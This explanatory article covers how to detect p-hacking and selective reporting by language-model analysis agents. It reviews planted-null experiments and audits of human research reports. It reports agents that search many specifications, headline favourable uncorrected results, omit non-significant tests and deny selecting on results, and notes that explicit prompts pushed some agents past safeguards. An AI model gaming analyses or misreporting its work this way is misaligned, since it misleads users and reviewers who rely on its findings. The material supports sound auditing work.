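# Detecting p-hacking and selective reporting in language-model analysis transcripts

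## P-hacking, selective reporting and the record an analysis agent leaves

P-hacking means trying different statistical analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then presenting that analysis as if it were the only one. Selective reporting means leaving out completed analyses because of their results. Both can make a nonexistent effect look well supported, and psychologists have studied them closely in research done by humans since about 2011.

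The same problem now arises with analysis agents, which are language models that write and run statistical code on a dataset and then report a result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) date the first such agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. They cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, said they used these agents regularly.

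A human analyst usually leaves a paper and perhaps a final script. An agent's run (one complete session from the prompt to the write-up) can also leave a transcript, which records the messages, any visible reasoning, the code executed and the outputs returned, in order. An auditor, whether a person, a program or another language model, can therefore compare what the agent did with what it reported.

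### The p-value and its behaviour when there is no effect

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that an effect is absent, such as that a job-training program does not change employment. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as its observed value. Suppose participants in the program have higher employment than non-participants and the test returns p = 0.03. If the program did nothing and the test's other assumptions held, a difference at least this large would appear in 3% of repeated samples.

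Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05, in large part out of habit. Wasserstein and Lazar open with an exchange by the statistician George Cobb, in which colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges taught it. They also warn that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and that it doesn't measure how large or important an effect is.

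Much of the work on detecting p-hacking depends on the fact that p-values are uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, so a value between 0.00 and 0.05 is as likely as one between 0.60 and 0.65. This is because a p-value gives the position of the observed result among all the results that chance alone could produce, and a chance result falls in the most extreme 5% of these 5% of the time.

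The formal argument is short. Let T be the test statistic, let large values of T count as extreme, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of T under the null hypothesis, so that F(t) is the probability that T is at most t. The p-value is then 1 − F(T). For any number u between 0 and 1:

Pr(p ≤ u) = Pr(F(T) ≥ 1 − u) = Pr(T ≥ F⁻¹(1 − u)) = 1 − (1 − u) = u

StatProofBook's *The p-value follows a uniform distribution under the null hypothesis* gives the equivalent proof for the lower tail. SAS's *The distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis* (2024) identifies the step as the probability integral transform, a standard result about applying a random variable's distribution function to the variable itself.

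The proof of uniformity assumes a continuous test statistic. With small samples and counted outcomes, only a limited number of p-values are possible, so their distribution is not uniform. *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (freerangestats.info, 2025) explores this by simulation. For example, an exact two-sided test of whether a coin is fair, based on ten tosses, has only six possible p-values. If the coin is fair, the p-value is at or below 0.05 only about 2% of the time. An auditor who expects uniform p-values from such tests will misread the data.

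### How false positives accumulate

A false positive is a significant result where the null hypothesis is true. Uniformity fixes its rate at 5% for a single test that the analyst chose in advance. If an analyst runs k independent tests and every null hypothesis is true, each test has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant, and the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

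1 − 0.95^k

This gives 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. With 100 tests it exceeds 99%.

Analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, because they share participants and often use related outcomes. The chance of at least one false positive still grows with each added analysis, but more slowly than it would if the analyses were independent. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect to measure how much ordinary flexibility in analysis raises this chance. An analyst who measured two outcomes correlated at 0.5, and tested each of them and their average, got at least one significant result 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. Simmons and colleagues then let the analyst also add ten observations per group after a non-significant first test, control for gender or its interaction with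 the treatment, and drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four kinds of flexibility combined, the rate reached 60.7%.

Statisticians have standard corrections for discounting the best of twenty tests, but a reader who learns of only one test has no reason to apply them. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore say that researchers should disclose every statistical analysis they conducted, every p-value they computed, and how they selected the ones they report. The concern also applies to agents. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four of them for a compelling finding in data with no effects, the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

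### Deliberate search, forking paths and omission

The word "p-hacking" suggests someone who keeps trying until a test succeeds. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this picture misses the more common problem. They write y for the data, T for the test and φ for the analyst's choices about outcomes, exclusions, covariates and so on, and they compare four procedures:

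- T(y): a single classical test with nothing to choose.
- T(y; φ): a test whose details the analyst fixed before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): one test, whose details would have been different had the data been different.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): many tests, of which the analyst reports the best. Gelman and Loken call this "fishing".

A specification is a full set of such choices (outcome, predictor, sample, covariates, model and test). The forking paths of the title are the specifications that an analyst would have followed if the data had been different. In Gelman and Loken's example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context.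 In either case the researcher may compute just one p-value and honestly say so, but the 5% limit on false positives no longer holds because several specifications could have led to a significant result.

A calculation by Gunsilius and colleagues shows that even a slight dependence on results can inflate the false-positive rate. An agent has two candidate analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. It therefore has a 95% chance of picking the first analysis if p is 0.05 and a 40% chance if p is 0.60. Under a true null hypothesis, the agent picks the first analysis half the time overall. In 9.75% of those cases, the p-value is at or below 0.05, because the area under 1 − t from 0 to 0.05 is 0.04875, and dividing by one half gives 0.0975. Running two independent tests and reporting the one with the smaller p-value gives the same error rate (1 − 0.95²),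 although the agent in this example follows no rule about significance.

Selective reporting concerns what the analyst leaves out, and it often accompanies the other two problems. Usage varies, and Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, define p-hacking itself as selectively reporting data and analyses. They use this practice to explain why nearly all published psychology experiments succeeded even though most had samples too small to detect their effects reliably. They argue that researchers seldom abandon a study after one disappointing test, and that the unreported failures are mostly failed analyses of published studies rather than whole failed studies, as the usual "file drawer" explanation held.

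None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute the behaviour to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the researcher's desire for a significant result. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, adds that focusing on misdeeds is harmful because it makes honest errors look like cheating and lets researchers who are not cheating assume their work is sound.

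An auditor can establish the important findings without knowing what the agent intended. Calling a search deliberate would require evidence of the agent's aims, and the agent's own account is weak evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues observed agents that selected strongly on results while claiming that they did not. To check for selective reporting, the auditor compares the tests in the transcript with those in the write-up and looks at the results of any that are missing. If an agent ran eighteen tests and omitted the seventeen that were not significant, it is hard to explain the omission without reference to the results. If only one test were missing, the auditor could not tell whether its result was the reason.

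Result-dependent choice is harder to establish, though again the agent's motive does not matter. The transcript shows whether a result came back before the agent changed its specification. That order is suggestive, but the agent might have made the same change whatever the result. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, argues that counting the analyses conducted is not enough, because a valid p-value depends on which analyses the researcher would have done with different data. What a human researcher would have done can usually only be guessed, and Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it might seem unfair to criticise people for it. An auditor can test what an agent would have done by running it again on different data.

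### One run, from prompt to write-up

The following example of an ordinary run uses one of the datasets that Gunsilius and colleagues built for their simulations. The dataset describes an imaginary employment program with 2,000 participants at four sites, half of them randomly assigned to the program. Nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, are each measured after 6 and after 12 months, giving eighteen possible outcome variables. The program affects none of them. The steps below follow their general description of how agents work, but the particular choices and p-values are illustrative.

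The researcher puts the data and a codebook in a folder and asks the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding", with freedom to explore. The transcript preserves this wording, but the write-up normally gives only the research question, so its readers don't know that the researcher asked for something compelling. Each transcript covers only the prompt used in that run, so a researcher who tried five prompts has five transcripts and may hand over just one. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) describes how researchers might keep rewording their prompts until the output agrees with a hypothesis, and it recommends recording the whole process of writing the prompt.

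During data inspection, the agent reads the codebook, prints a few rows, counts missing values and tabulates average outcomes for the two groups. The transcript contains each command and its output, but the write-up has only a sentence or two about the sample. The table of group averages indicates which outcomes differ, so the agent's later choice of outcome may depend on the data, even if it computes only one p-value.

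The agent first regresses employment at 12 months on assignment to the program and obtains p = 0.41. The transcript records the code and output in order. If the write-up omits this result, its reader cannot tell that employment was the agent's first choice of outcome.

The agent next writes a loop that tests the other seventeen outcomes. The smallest p-value is 0.08, for psychological distress at 6 months. It falls to 0.06 when the agent adds baseline covariates, and to 0.03 when the agent then restricts the sample to parents. The transcript now contains twenty tests in the order the agent ran them. It may also contain a stated reason for each change, such as that unemployment puts more strain on families.

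Stated reasons of this kind can be sensible and still depend on the result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and had them analyse the same survey data on support for the welfare state. Two agents obtained nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and proposed a model that adjusts for those differences. Many methodologists would accept that adjustment, so a good reason does not show that the agent would have given it after a result that fit its belief.

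In its write-up, the agent reports that the program reduced psychological distress at 6 months among parents, with p = 0.03, and describes the covariates and the model correctly. Every sentence about the method may be accurate, but the transcript contains nineteen other tests that the write-up doesn't mention. One sentence saying that the agent had examined eighteen outcomes and then tried a subgroup would have changed how a careful reader interpreted the result.

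Checking the reported analysis more carefully would not recover this information. The agents that Miao and colleagues studied fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then, as instructed, reported one of the hundred. A separate AI reviewer judged 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%) free of major methodological errors. Human experts examined 40 of them and, by majority, passed 31. The reviewers read a summary of the chosen specification and judged whether it contained a serious error. They were not looking for selection, so the figures do not measure how well experts detect it, but they do show that an analysis picked from a hundred can pass a competent methodological review. Each reported analysis cost about $1.68 and took roughly 15 minutes to produce.

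An auditor who has both the transcript and the write-up therefore has four questions to answer. Which analyses did the agent run? Which did it report? Did it choose what to report based on the results? And how much more accurately can the auditor answer these questions with the transcript than with the write-up alone? Counting the analyses mostly answers the first two, although a count can miss hundreds of tests run in a single loop. The third requires evidence of what the agent would have done with other data, and the fourth requires comparing auditors who have the transcript with auditors who do not.

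## What agents report when the data contain no effect

An auditor usually cannot tell whether a significant result from real data is a false positive, because nobody knows the true effect. In planted-null datasets, which researchers build or shuffle so that the effect in question is absent, every significant estimate of that effect is a false positive. A valid test chosen in advance would produce one about 5% of the time. If an agent reports false positives far more often, either its tests are faulty or it chose among them based on their results.

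### How researchers plant a null

The most direct method is simulation. For the imaginary employment program described above, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote an equation for every variable. A participant has a job at follow-up if

C + 0.8 × D₀ − 0.4 + noise > 0

Here C is an unobserved trait that depends partly on education, age and the local labour market, and D₀ is 1 if the participant had a job at the start and 0 otherwise. Assignment to the program is not in this equation or those for the other outcomes, so it has exactly zero effect on all of them. Adding 0.28 to the left-hand side for people in the program produces data with a known effect, a rise of 6.2 percentage points in employment at 12 months.

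Simulated data can be artificially tidy, and an agent might behave differently with them than with real data. Permutation avoids this by keeping a real dataset and reassigning one variable at random. Gunsilius and colleagues took two published randomised trials, one of a workplace wellness program and one of financial information for mothers, and shuffled which participants were labelled as treated. To a third study, a survey experiment on ethical shopping, they added a column for an intervention that never took place. The participants, outcomes and correlations among outcomes did not change.

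The researcher has to shuffle at the right level. In the survey data Miao and colleagues used, everyone interviewed in the same country and wave shares the same immigration figures. The team therefore shuffled the figures among the roughly 107 country-wave combinations and left the attitudes within each combination unchanged.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column independently. This breaks all the relationships in the dataset, so the researcher doesn't need to guess which variables the agent will use. It also produces implausible rows, such as a very young person with a very long marriage, which an agent might notice. Similarly, in early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents spent part of their runs trying to reconcile a codebook with data that no longer matched it. Rewolinski and colleagues leave methods that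 keep the relationships among covariates realistic for future work.

With all three methods, the effect is absent from the process that generated the data, but any one sample will still contain chance differences. An agent that looks at eighteen outcomes will often find one that seems promising. Measuring a false-positive rate therefore takes many planted-null datasets, with at least one run on each.

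### Asking for one compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from the employment trial. The codebook told the agent to regress an outcome on assignment to the program by least squares, with robust standard errors. It left open the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the exact regression. The share of runs in which the agent's main finding had p at or below 0.05 was:

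- 98% for GPT-6-Luna (97 of 99 datasets, after the agent's code failed on one)
- 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol
- 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5
- 54% for Claude Opus 5.5

If an analyst runs k independent tests on data with no effect and reports the best one, the chance that it is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k. That chance is about 54% for 15 tests and 98% for 76. The agents' tests were correlated, so 15 and 76 are not estimates of how many they ran.

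Faulty tests do not explain the rates. In a companion experiment whose original data did contain a real effect, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on thousands of new datasets with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected from valid tests. The tests therefore worked as intended on data the agents had not used to choose them.

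The pattern also held in real data. GPT-6-Luna analysed 102 datasets made from the three published studies and reported a significant effect of the fake treatment in 97.1% of them. The rate for each study was between 94% and 100%. To keep the agent from recalling the published results, Gunsilius and colleagues renamed the variables, changed the years and removed anything that could identify the studies. They then searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions, including reruns, and found no mention of the studies' authors or titles.

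The prompt may account for some of this behaviour. It asked for a compelling finding, left the agent free to explore, and told it that a team needed the result to motivate its next study. It also told the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Gunsilius and colleagues call this relatively mild pressure, and the prompt did not ask for a significant result. Still, asking for one compelling finding from eighteen outcomes amounts to asking the agent to search, and a human assistant might well respond by bringing back the strongest result. Gunsilius and colleagues also withheld the published studies' preregistered analysis plans, because a plan would have interfered with the behaviour they wanted to observe. The rates apply to agents with an open brief and an incentive to find something, and an agent with a single prespecified hypothesis could do much better.

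The agents sometimes disclosed their search. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant main findings for multiple testing, with a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own counts. GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58%. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline result. Depending on the agent, the opening of the written report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, and 31% to 85% of openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. Someone who read only the opening would therefore often not learn about the search, even when the full write-up disclosed it.

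A reader who sees only that GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result learns almost nothing about whether the program works. The agent reported one in 97 of 99 datasets with no effect, and in all 99 usable datasets when Gunsilius and colleagues made the program raise employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. Its success with real effects was also partly accidental, because in 12 of the 99 datasets with the effect, its main finding concerned an outcome that the program did not change. A test of employment at 12 months, fixed in advance, was significant in 78.8% of the datasets with the effect and would be significant in about 5% of those without it.

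### Asking a yes-or-no question

Rewolinski and colleagues gave their agent much less reason to search. They used GPT-5.2-Codex and eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark of published data paired with research questions, such as whether soccer players with dark skin receive more red cards. The agent answered each question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and explained its reasoning. In the prompt, they told it to take statistical significance into account and to answer no when evidence for a relationship was lacking.

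For each dataset, the agent completed 100 runs on the original data and 100 on data with every column shuffled. Each hundred comprised five variations of 20 runs:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- shuffling the column names
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer was no

These variations should not change a competent analyst's conclusion, and they had little influence on the agent. The type of variation accounted for less than 6% of the variance in scores on any dataset.

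On shuffled data, the agent usually concluded correctly that there was no effect. Its average score ranged from 7 to 32 across the eleven datasets, well below the midpoint of 50. But individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points on two datasets, and in some runs the agent confidently reported an effect.

Rewolinski and colleagues turned the two sets of scores into a pair of checks. The Yes check asks whether the average score on the original data is above 50. It resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times and calculates how often the resampled average is 50 or lower. The Overlap check compares the distribution of scores on the original data, f_alt, with the distribution on shuffled data, f_null:

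OVL = ∫ min(f_alt(x), f_null(x)) dx

The result is 0 if the distributions share no scores and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit for passing at 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. In the clearest pass, on whether instructors' looks affect their teaching ratings, the agent averaged 70 on the original data and 7 on the shuffled data, with essentially no overlap. The remaining dataset, on student-teacher ratios and school performance, passed the Yes check with an average of 56 but failed the overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on gender and mortgage approval averaged 53 but passed both checks because its overlap was 0.10.

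On shuffled school data the agent's scores averaged 17, so it rarely reported an effect in noise. Its scores on the original data had a standard deviation of 20, and much of the overlap probably comes from runs on that data in which the agent answered no. An agent can therefore fail the Overlap check because it is inconsistent about real data, even if it seldom makes false claims about noise. These scores suggest a milder interpretation than that of Rewolinski and colleagues, who take the school result to mean that the agent answered yes on grounds that may not come from the data.

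Single runs were much less reliable than averages. On each of the eleven original datasets, at least one run gave an affirmative answer, although six datasets failed at least one check. For eight of the eleven, five to ten runs were enough to match the classification from the full set more than 95% of the time, but the mortgage dataset needed close to 100.

Comparison data with an effect of exactly zero can also set too easy a standard. Rewolinski and colleagues built synthetic outcomes in which the other variables explained a chosen share of the variance. When they set that share to 1% and used those data as the comparison, the agent's average scores for the soccer and mortgage questions moved above 50. Large datasets can make very small relationships statistically significant, so an agent may correctly report that an effect exists without helping someone decide whether it matters.

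### Why the agent said yes to shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues read the explanations given for the false affirmations and attribute the vast majority to at least one of two causes. They don't give a separate count for each cause.

One cause was misreading p-values. Asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent compared the two groups and obtained p = 0.78, then fitted a logistic regression and obtained p = 0.87. Both values are consistent with noise, but the agent still concluded that the data supported the claim and gave a score of 80. The agent didn't need to search through analyses to make this error, so an auditor who looked only for p-hacking would miss it.

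The other cause was trying several models and trusting the one with the most significant result. In shuffled data on chimpanzees cracking nuts, the agent was asked whether age, sex and help from another chimpanzee influence efficiency, and it fitted a Poisson model, a negative binomial model and an ordinary linear regression. The negative binomial model gave p = 0.012 for sex, but age and help were not significant, and the linear regression showed no significant effects. The agent answered with a weak yes, with a score of 60. It had a legitimate reason for preferring the negative binomial model, since the counts varied far more than a Poisson model allows. In another run, on whether children's social learning varies with culture and age, the agent found no age trend and no difference between sites in overall social learning, but it gave a score of 70 after finding that some sites differed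 in how strongly children followed the majority.

Both questions had several parts, so the agent had several chances to find a significant result even before it tried a second model. The prompt did not specify whether a significant result for one part should count as a yes to the whole question.

In both examples, the agent's explanation also described the non-significant results, so an auditor who compared the analyses it ran with the ones it described might find nothing missing. The agent gave too much weight to a single favourable result, which an auditor can find by comparing the conclusion with the evidence listed beside it.

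A second agent did little to help judge the conclusions. Rewolinski and colleagues had this agent review each run's code and conclusion and predict how often a slightly different analysis would give a higher score. The correlation between its predictions and the actual frequencies was 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where there was no effect to find.

### Giving the agent a belief to start from

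An agent can also search for a result in a particular direction. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs on four topics: immigration, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each belief was a short paragraph based on a position in the literature. The prompt told the agent to analyse the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result. They ran 20 agents per belief on each topic, for a total of 160 runs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

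On the real immigration data, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrant share. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures, the gap between the agents shrank to 0.008, which was still significantly different from zero (p = 1 × 10⁻⁶). About two-fifths of the gap therefore remained when the data contained no relationship between immigration and welfare support. The gap measures how much estimates differ with the agents' beliefs, so it cannot be compared directly with the false-positive rates that Gunsilius and colleagues report.

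Each agent logged all 100 of its specifications, so Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap between agents with opposing beliefs developed in the unshuffled data. After the first of the ten rounds, these agents' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap then widened, and they count its growth between rounds one and ten as the effect of exploration. They count the further increase, from the round-ten average to the single analysis each agent reported, as the effect of selection. Both effects contributed substantially on every question.

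The immigration runs show how exploration can favour one conclusion. Specifications that measured the stock of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that measured the yearly flow tended to give positive ones. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock measure. Either measure is defensible. But the agents saw the estimates from each round before designing the next, so what Miao and colleagues call exploration may already include a good deal of selection based on results. An auditor who examined only the final choice among the 100 models would miss this earlier selection.

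The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs on any question, so the review did not reveal which belief an agent had started from. The overall pass rate was 86%, but this was after another agent had checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. Individual human experts had an average pass rate of 69%, compared with 78% by majority vote, and their agreement with one another was modest.

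The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses that both had judged, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time, because most of their verdicts would be passes. Miao and colleagues adjust for chance differently and describe the agreement as moderate, but the results are still poor evidence that the AI reviewer can pick out the same bad analyses as the experts.

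### Why the experiments give such different answers

The planted-null experiments differ in what they asked of the agent and in what they measured:

| Experiment | Source of the null | Request to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulated trial | Equations without a program effect | One compelling finding, with a free choice of outcome | Significant in 54% to 98% of runs, depending on the model |
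| Gunsilius and colleagues, published studies | Shuffled or invented treatment | One compelling finding, with a free choice of outcome | Significant in 97.1% of runs |
| Rewolinski and colleagues | Every column shuffled | A score from no to yes on a set question | Average scores of 7 to 32 out of 100, with some strong affirmations |
| Miao and colleagues | Immigration figures shuffled between countries and waves | A rigorous analysis, after a statement of belief | A gap of 0.008 between opposing beliefs |

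Asking for a compelling finding seems to matter a great deal. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment on unshuffled data with the original prompts and three language models. Their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar to those of Miao and colleagues. Significant negative effects were reported by 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents, and significant positive effects by 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents. No agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief, even though these agents were also told to fit 100 statistical models and the Sonnet 4.6 runs had shown that the data could yield significant results in both directions. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97 of 99 null datasets when the prompt asked for something compelling. Having many statistical models to choose from was evidently not enough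 to make GPT-6-Luna choose a favourable one. The request for a compelling finding probably had more influence, although the two experiments also used different data.

In repeating the study, Gunsilius and colleagues also found errors in the data file that Miao and colleagues distributed. Some respondents had the wrong country, and some outcome columns corresponded to the wrong questions. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file and found a similar gap for Sonnet 4.6 with either version, so the errors do not explain the original result.

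*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues, 2026) and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) examined outright requests to p-hack. According to Miao and colleagues, both found that explicit prompting could push agents past their safeguards and into inflating estimates, whereas ordinary prompts, and prompts that merely favoured one direction, shifted the estimates only modestly. An agent that resists an instruction to p-hack may still search through analyses and select a favourable one when a user asks for something compelling, because that request contains nothing to refuse. An auditor who tests an agent only with blatant requests could therefore be falsely reassured.

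Agents' freedom to choose an analysis also matters, but narrowing the question removes only some of that freedom. Rewolinski and colleagues asked about particular relationships, and their agent usually recognised noise. Gunsilius and colleagues let their agent choose among eighteen outcomes and define any subgroup. Miao and colleagues, however, also ran a version of the immigration experiment in which every agent had to estimate the effect of the same immigration measure on the same welfare score. A similar gap remained between agents with different beliefs, since they could still choose the sample, the covariates and the model.

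Models differ widely even with the same prompt and data, with rates ranging from 54% to 98%. These rates can't be used to rank models by trustworthiness, because a single model can behave differently from one task to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated null datasets. But when Gunsilius and colleagues gave it real data on minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result, it declined to lead with that result, explaining that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. Reruns on altered data showed no sign that its choice of analysis depended on significance. Recognizing the famous study behind the data, which it mentioned in 18.7% of its logs, might have made the model more careful, but it behaved almost the same after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data's origin. A false-positive rate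 measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to another. An auditor who wants to know how often an agent finds effects in noise should test it on a version of the dataset at hand that contains no effect, using the user's own prompt.

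## What auditors can learn from a human paper

Researchers can measure how often an agent reports false positives because they can run it hundreds of times on data with no effect. People usually run a study only once, and the paper contains only the analyses its authors chose to keep, so readers don't know how many tests the authors ran. The Bonferroni correction, a simple correction for multiple testing, divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. A p-value of 0.03 is significant if the authors ran one test, but not if they ran eighteen, because the threshold falls to 0.0028.

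Auditors of human research have looked for something to compare with the paper, such as a trial protocol, a questionnaire, the researchers' own account or the original data.

### How much the published record leaves out

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to classify articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, 18% reported a null (non-significant) one, and just 1.7% reported only null results.

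To find out how many null results there should have been, Briggs and colleagues calculated the probability ρ that a single test comes out null:

ρ = 1 − πφ − (1 − π)α

Here π is the share of tests that look for a real effect, φ is statistical power (the chance that a test detects such an effect), and α is the 5% false-positive rate. They took a power of 0.25 from earlier research on political science and assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the tests look for real effects. This gives ρ = 0.80. A study with five independent tests would then produce only null results 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The abstracts they observed imply that such a study has only about a 4% chance of being published with any of its null results in the abstract. This chance stayed below 10% under the other assumptions they tried.

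Preregistered studies, whose authors file a plan in advance, did somewhat better, with 6.3% reporting only null results. Briggs and colleagues also cite a comparison from psychology, where 96% of standard articles had significant results but only 44% of registered reports did. Journals review the plan for a registered report before anyone knows the results, so they have less opportunity to favor significant results.

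These figures describe whole literatures. They combine studies that researchers abandoned or p-hacked, papers that mentioned null results only in the body, and papers that editors rejected. Even if the figures show that null results are missing from a discipline, an auditor can't tell from them whether any are missing from a particular paper.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

Before a trial begins, medical researchers write a protocol that lists the outcomes they intend to measure and usually names one or more as primary. An auditor can compare this list with the published results. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) makes this comparison for 102 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. The protocols and articles contained 3,736 outcomes.

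Among the trials that measured efficacy, 71% left at least one efficacy outcome out of their published results. Of the 82 trials with an identifiable primary outcome, 51 (62%) had changed, added or dropped one, and none of their articles mentioned amending the protocol. The odds of being fully reported were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones. For example, authors who fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of non-significant ones would produce that ratio. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* found a similar association, with an odds ratio of 2.0 for efficacy outcomes.

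Showing that results caused a particular change is much harder. Chan and colleagues found that changes to primary outcomes favoured significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and non-significant results in 14. Another 11 trials had changes in both directions, and the remaining 10 had too little information to tell. Some of the changes towards non-significance may still have been selective, since a company testing a drug might prefer a non-significant result for a side effect. But these numbers give auditors little support for treating every switched outcome as p-hacking.

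The odds ratio is also based on incomplete data. Chan and colleagues could calculate it for only 50 of the 99 trials with efficacy outcomes, and they did not know the statistical significance of 22% of the efficacy outcomes. An auditor can learn from a protocol what the researchers planned to measure, but not what they found.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The researchers compared each report with a protocol from before the trial or, if none was available, with the trial's public registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the report disclosed the change, because there are often good reasons for one. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undisclosed discrepancies. The reports omitted 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying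 that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

This work was slow and required judgement. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, and at least two people checked each assessment. In one dispute, the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that a supposedly missing outcome, the response to hepatitis C treatment at week 4, was in a table. The table gave results for the fourth week of treatment, but the trial's researchers had planned to report the fourth week after treatment ended. A program that matched outcomes by name could easily have made the same mistake. For another trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period.

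Even with a clear protocol, researchers can measure the outcome they planned and still choose among covariates, exclusions and models after seeing the results. *Evidence for the selective reporting of analyses and discrepancies in clinical trials* describes this as analysis reporting bias, which works in much the same way as bias in the choice of outcomes. An auditor can find it by comparing the protocol with the report only if the protocol specified the analysis. The comparison also misses any unplanned analysis that the researchers tried and then dropped, because it appears in neither document.

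### Comparing the questionnaire with the paper

Survey experiments can give auditors a more complete list of what researchers measured. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a program funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs researchers' experiments on representative samples of American adults. It makes the questionnaires public, so an auditor can see every experimental condition and every question, including those the paper doesn't mention.

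In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015) compared these questionnaires with the resulting papers. According to Chris Blattman's blog (2015), they began with 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, 53 of which had appeared in political science journals. About 30% of the papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, and about 60% reported fewer outcomes. Roughly 80% left out at least one condition or outcome.

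TESS also releases the data, so an auditor can calculate the results the authors left out. In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco and colleagues did this for published psychology experiments from the program. About 40% of the studies did not fully report their experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all their outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be significant. This comparison is better evidence of selection than a missing outcome alone, because it shows how the omitted results differed from the reported ones.

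The program also lets researchers count whole studies that were never published. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 TESS studies and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 percentage points more likely to be written up. Much of the selection therefore happened before any editor saw a paper.

A questionnaire shows what researchers measured, but not which analyses they ran. Eighteen questions could lead to eighteen tests, or to hundreds if the researchers tried subgroups, covariates and combined scales. Some omissions are innocent, since researchers may include a question only to check that participants understood the task, or may save an outcome for another paper. Franco and colleagues could calculate the result for an omitted outcome, but they could not tell whether the original researchers had done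 so.

### Asking the researchers

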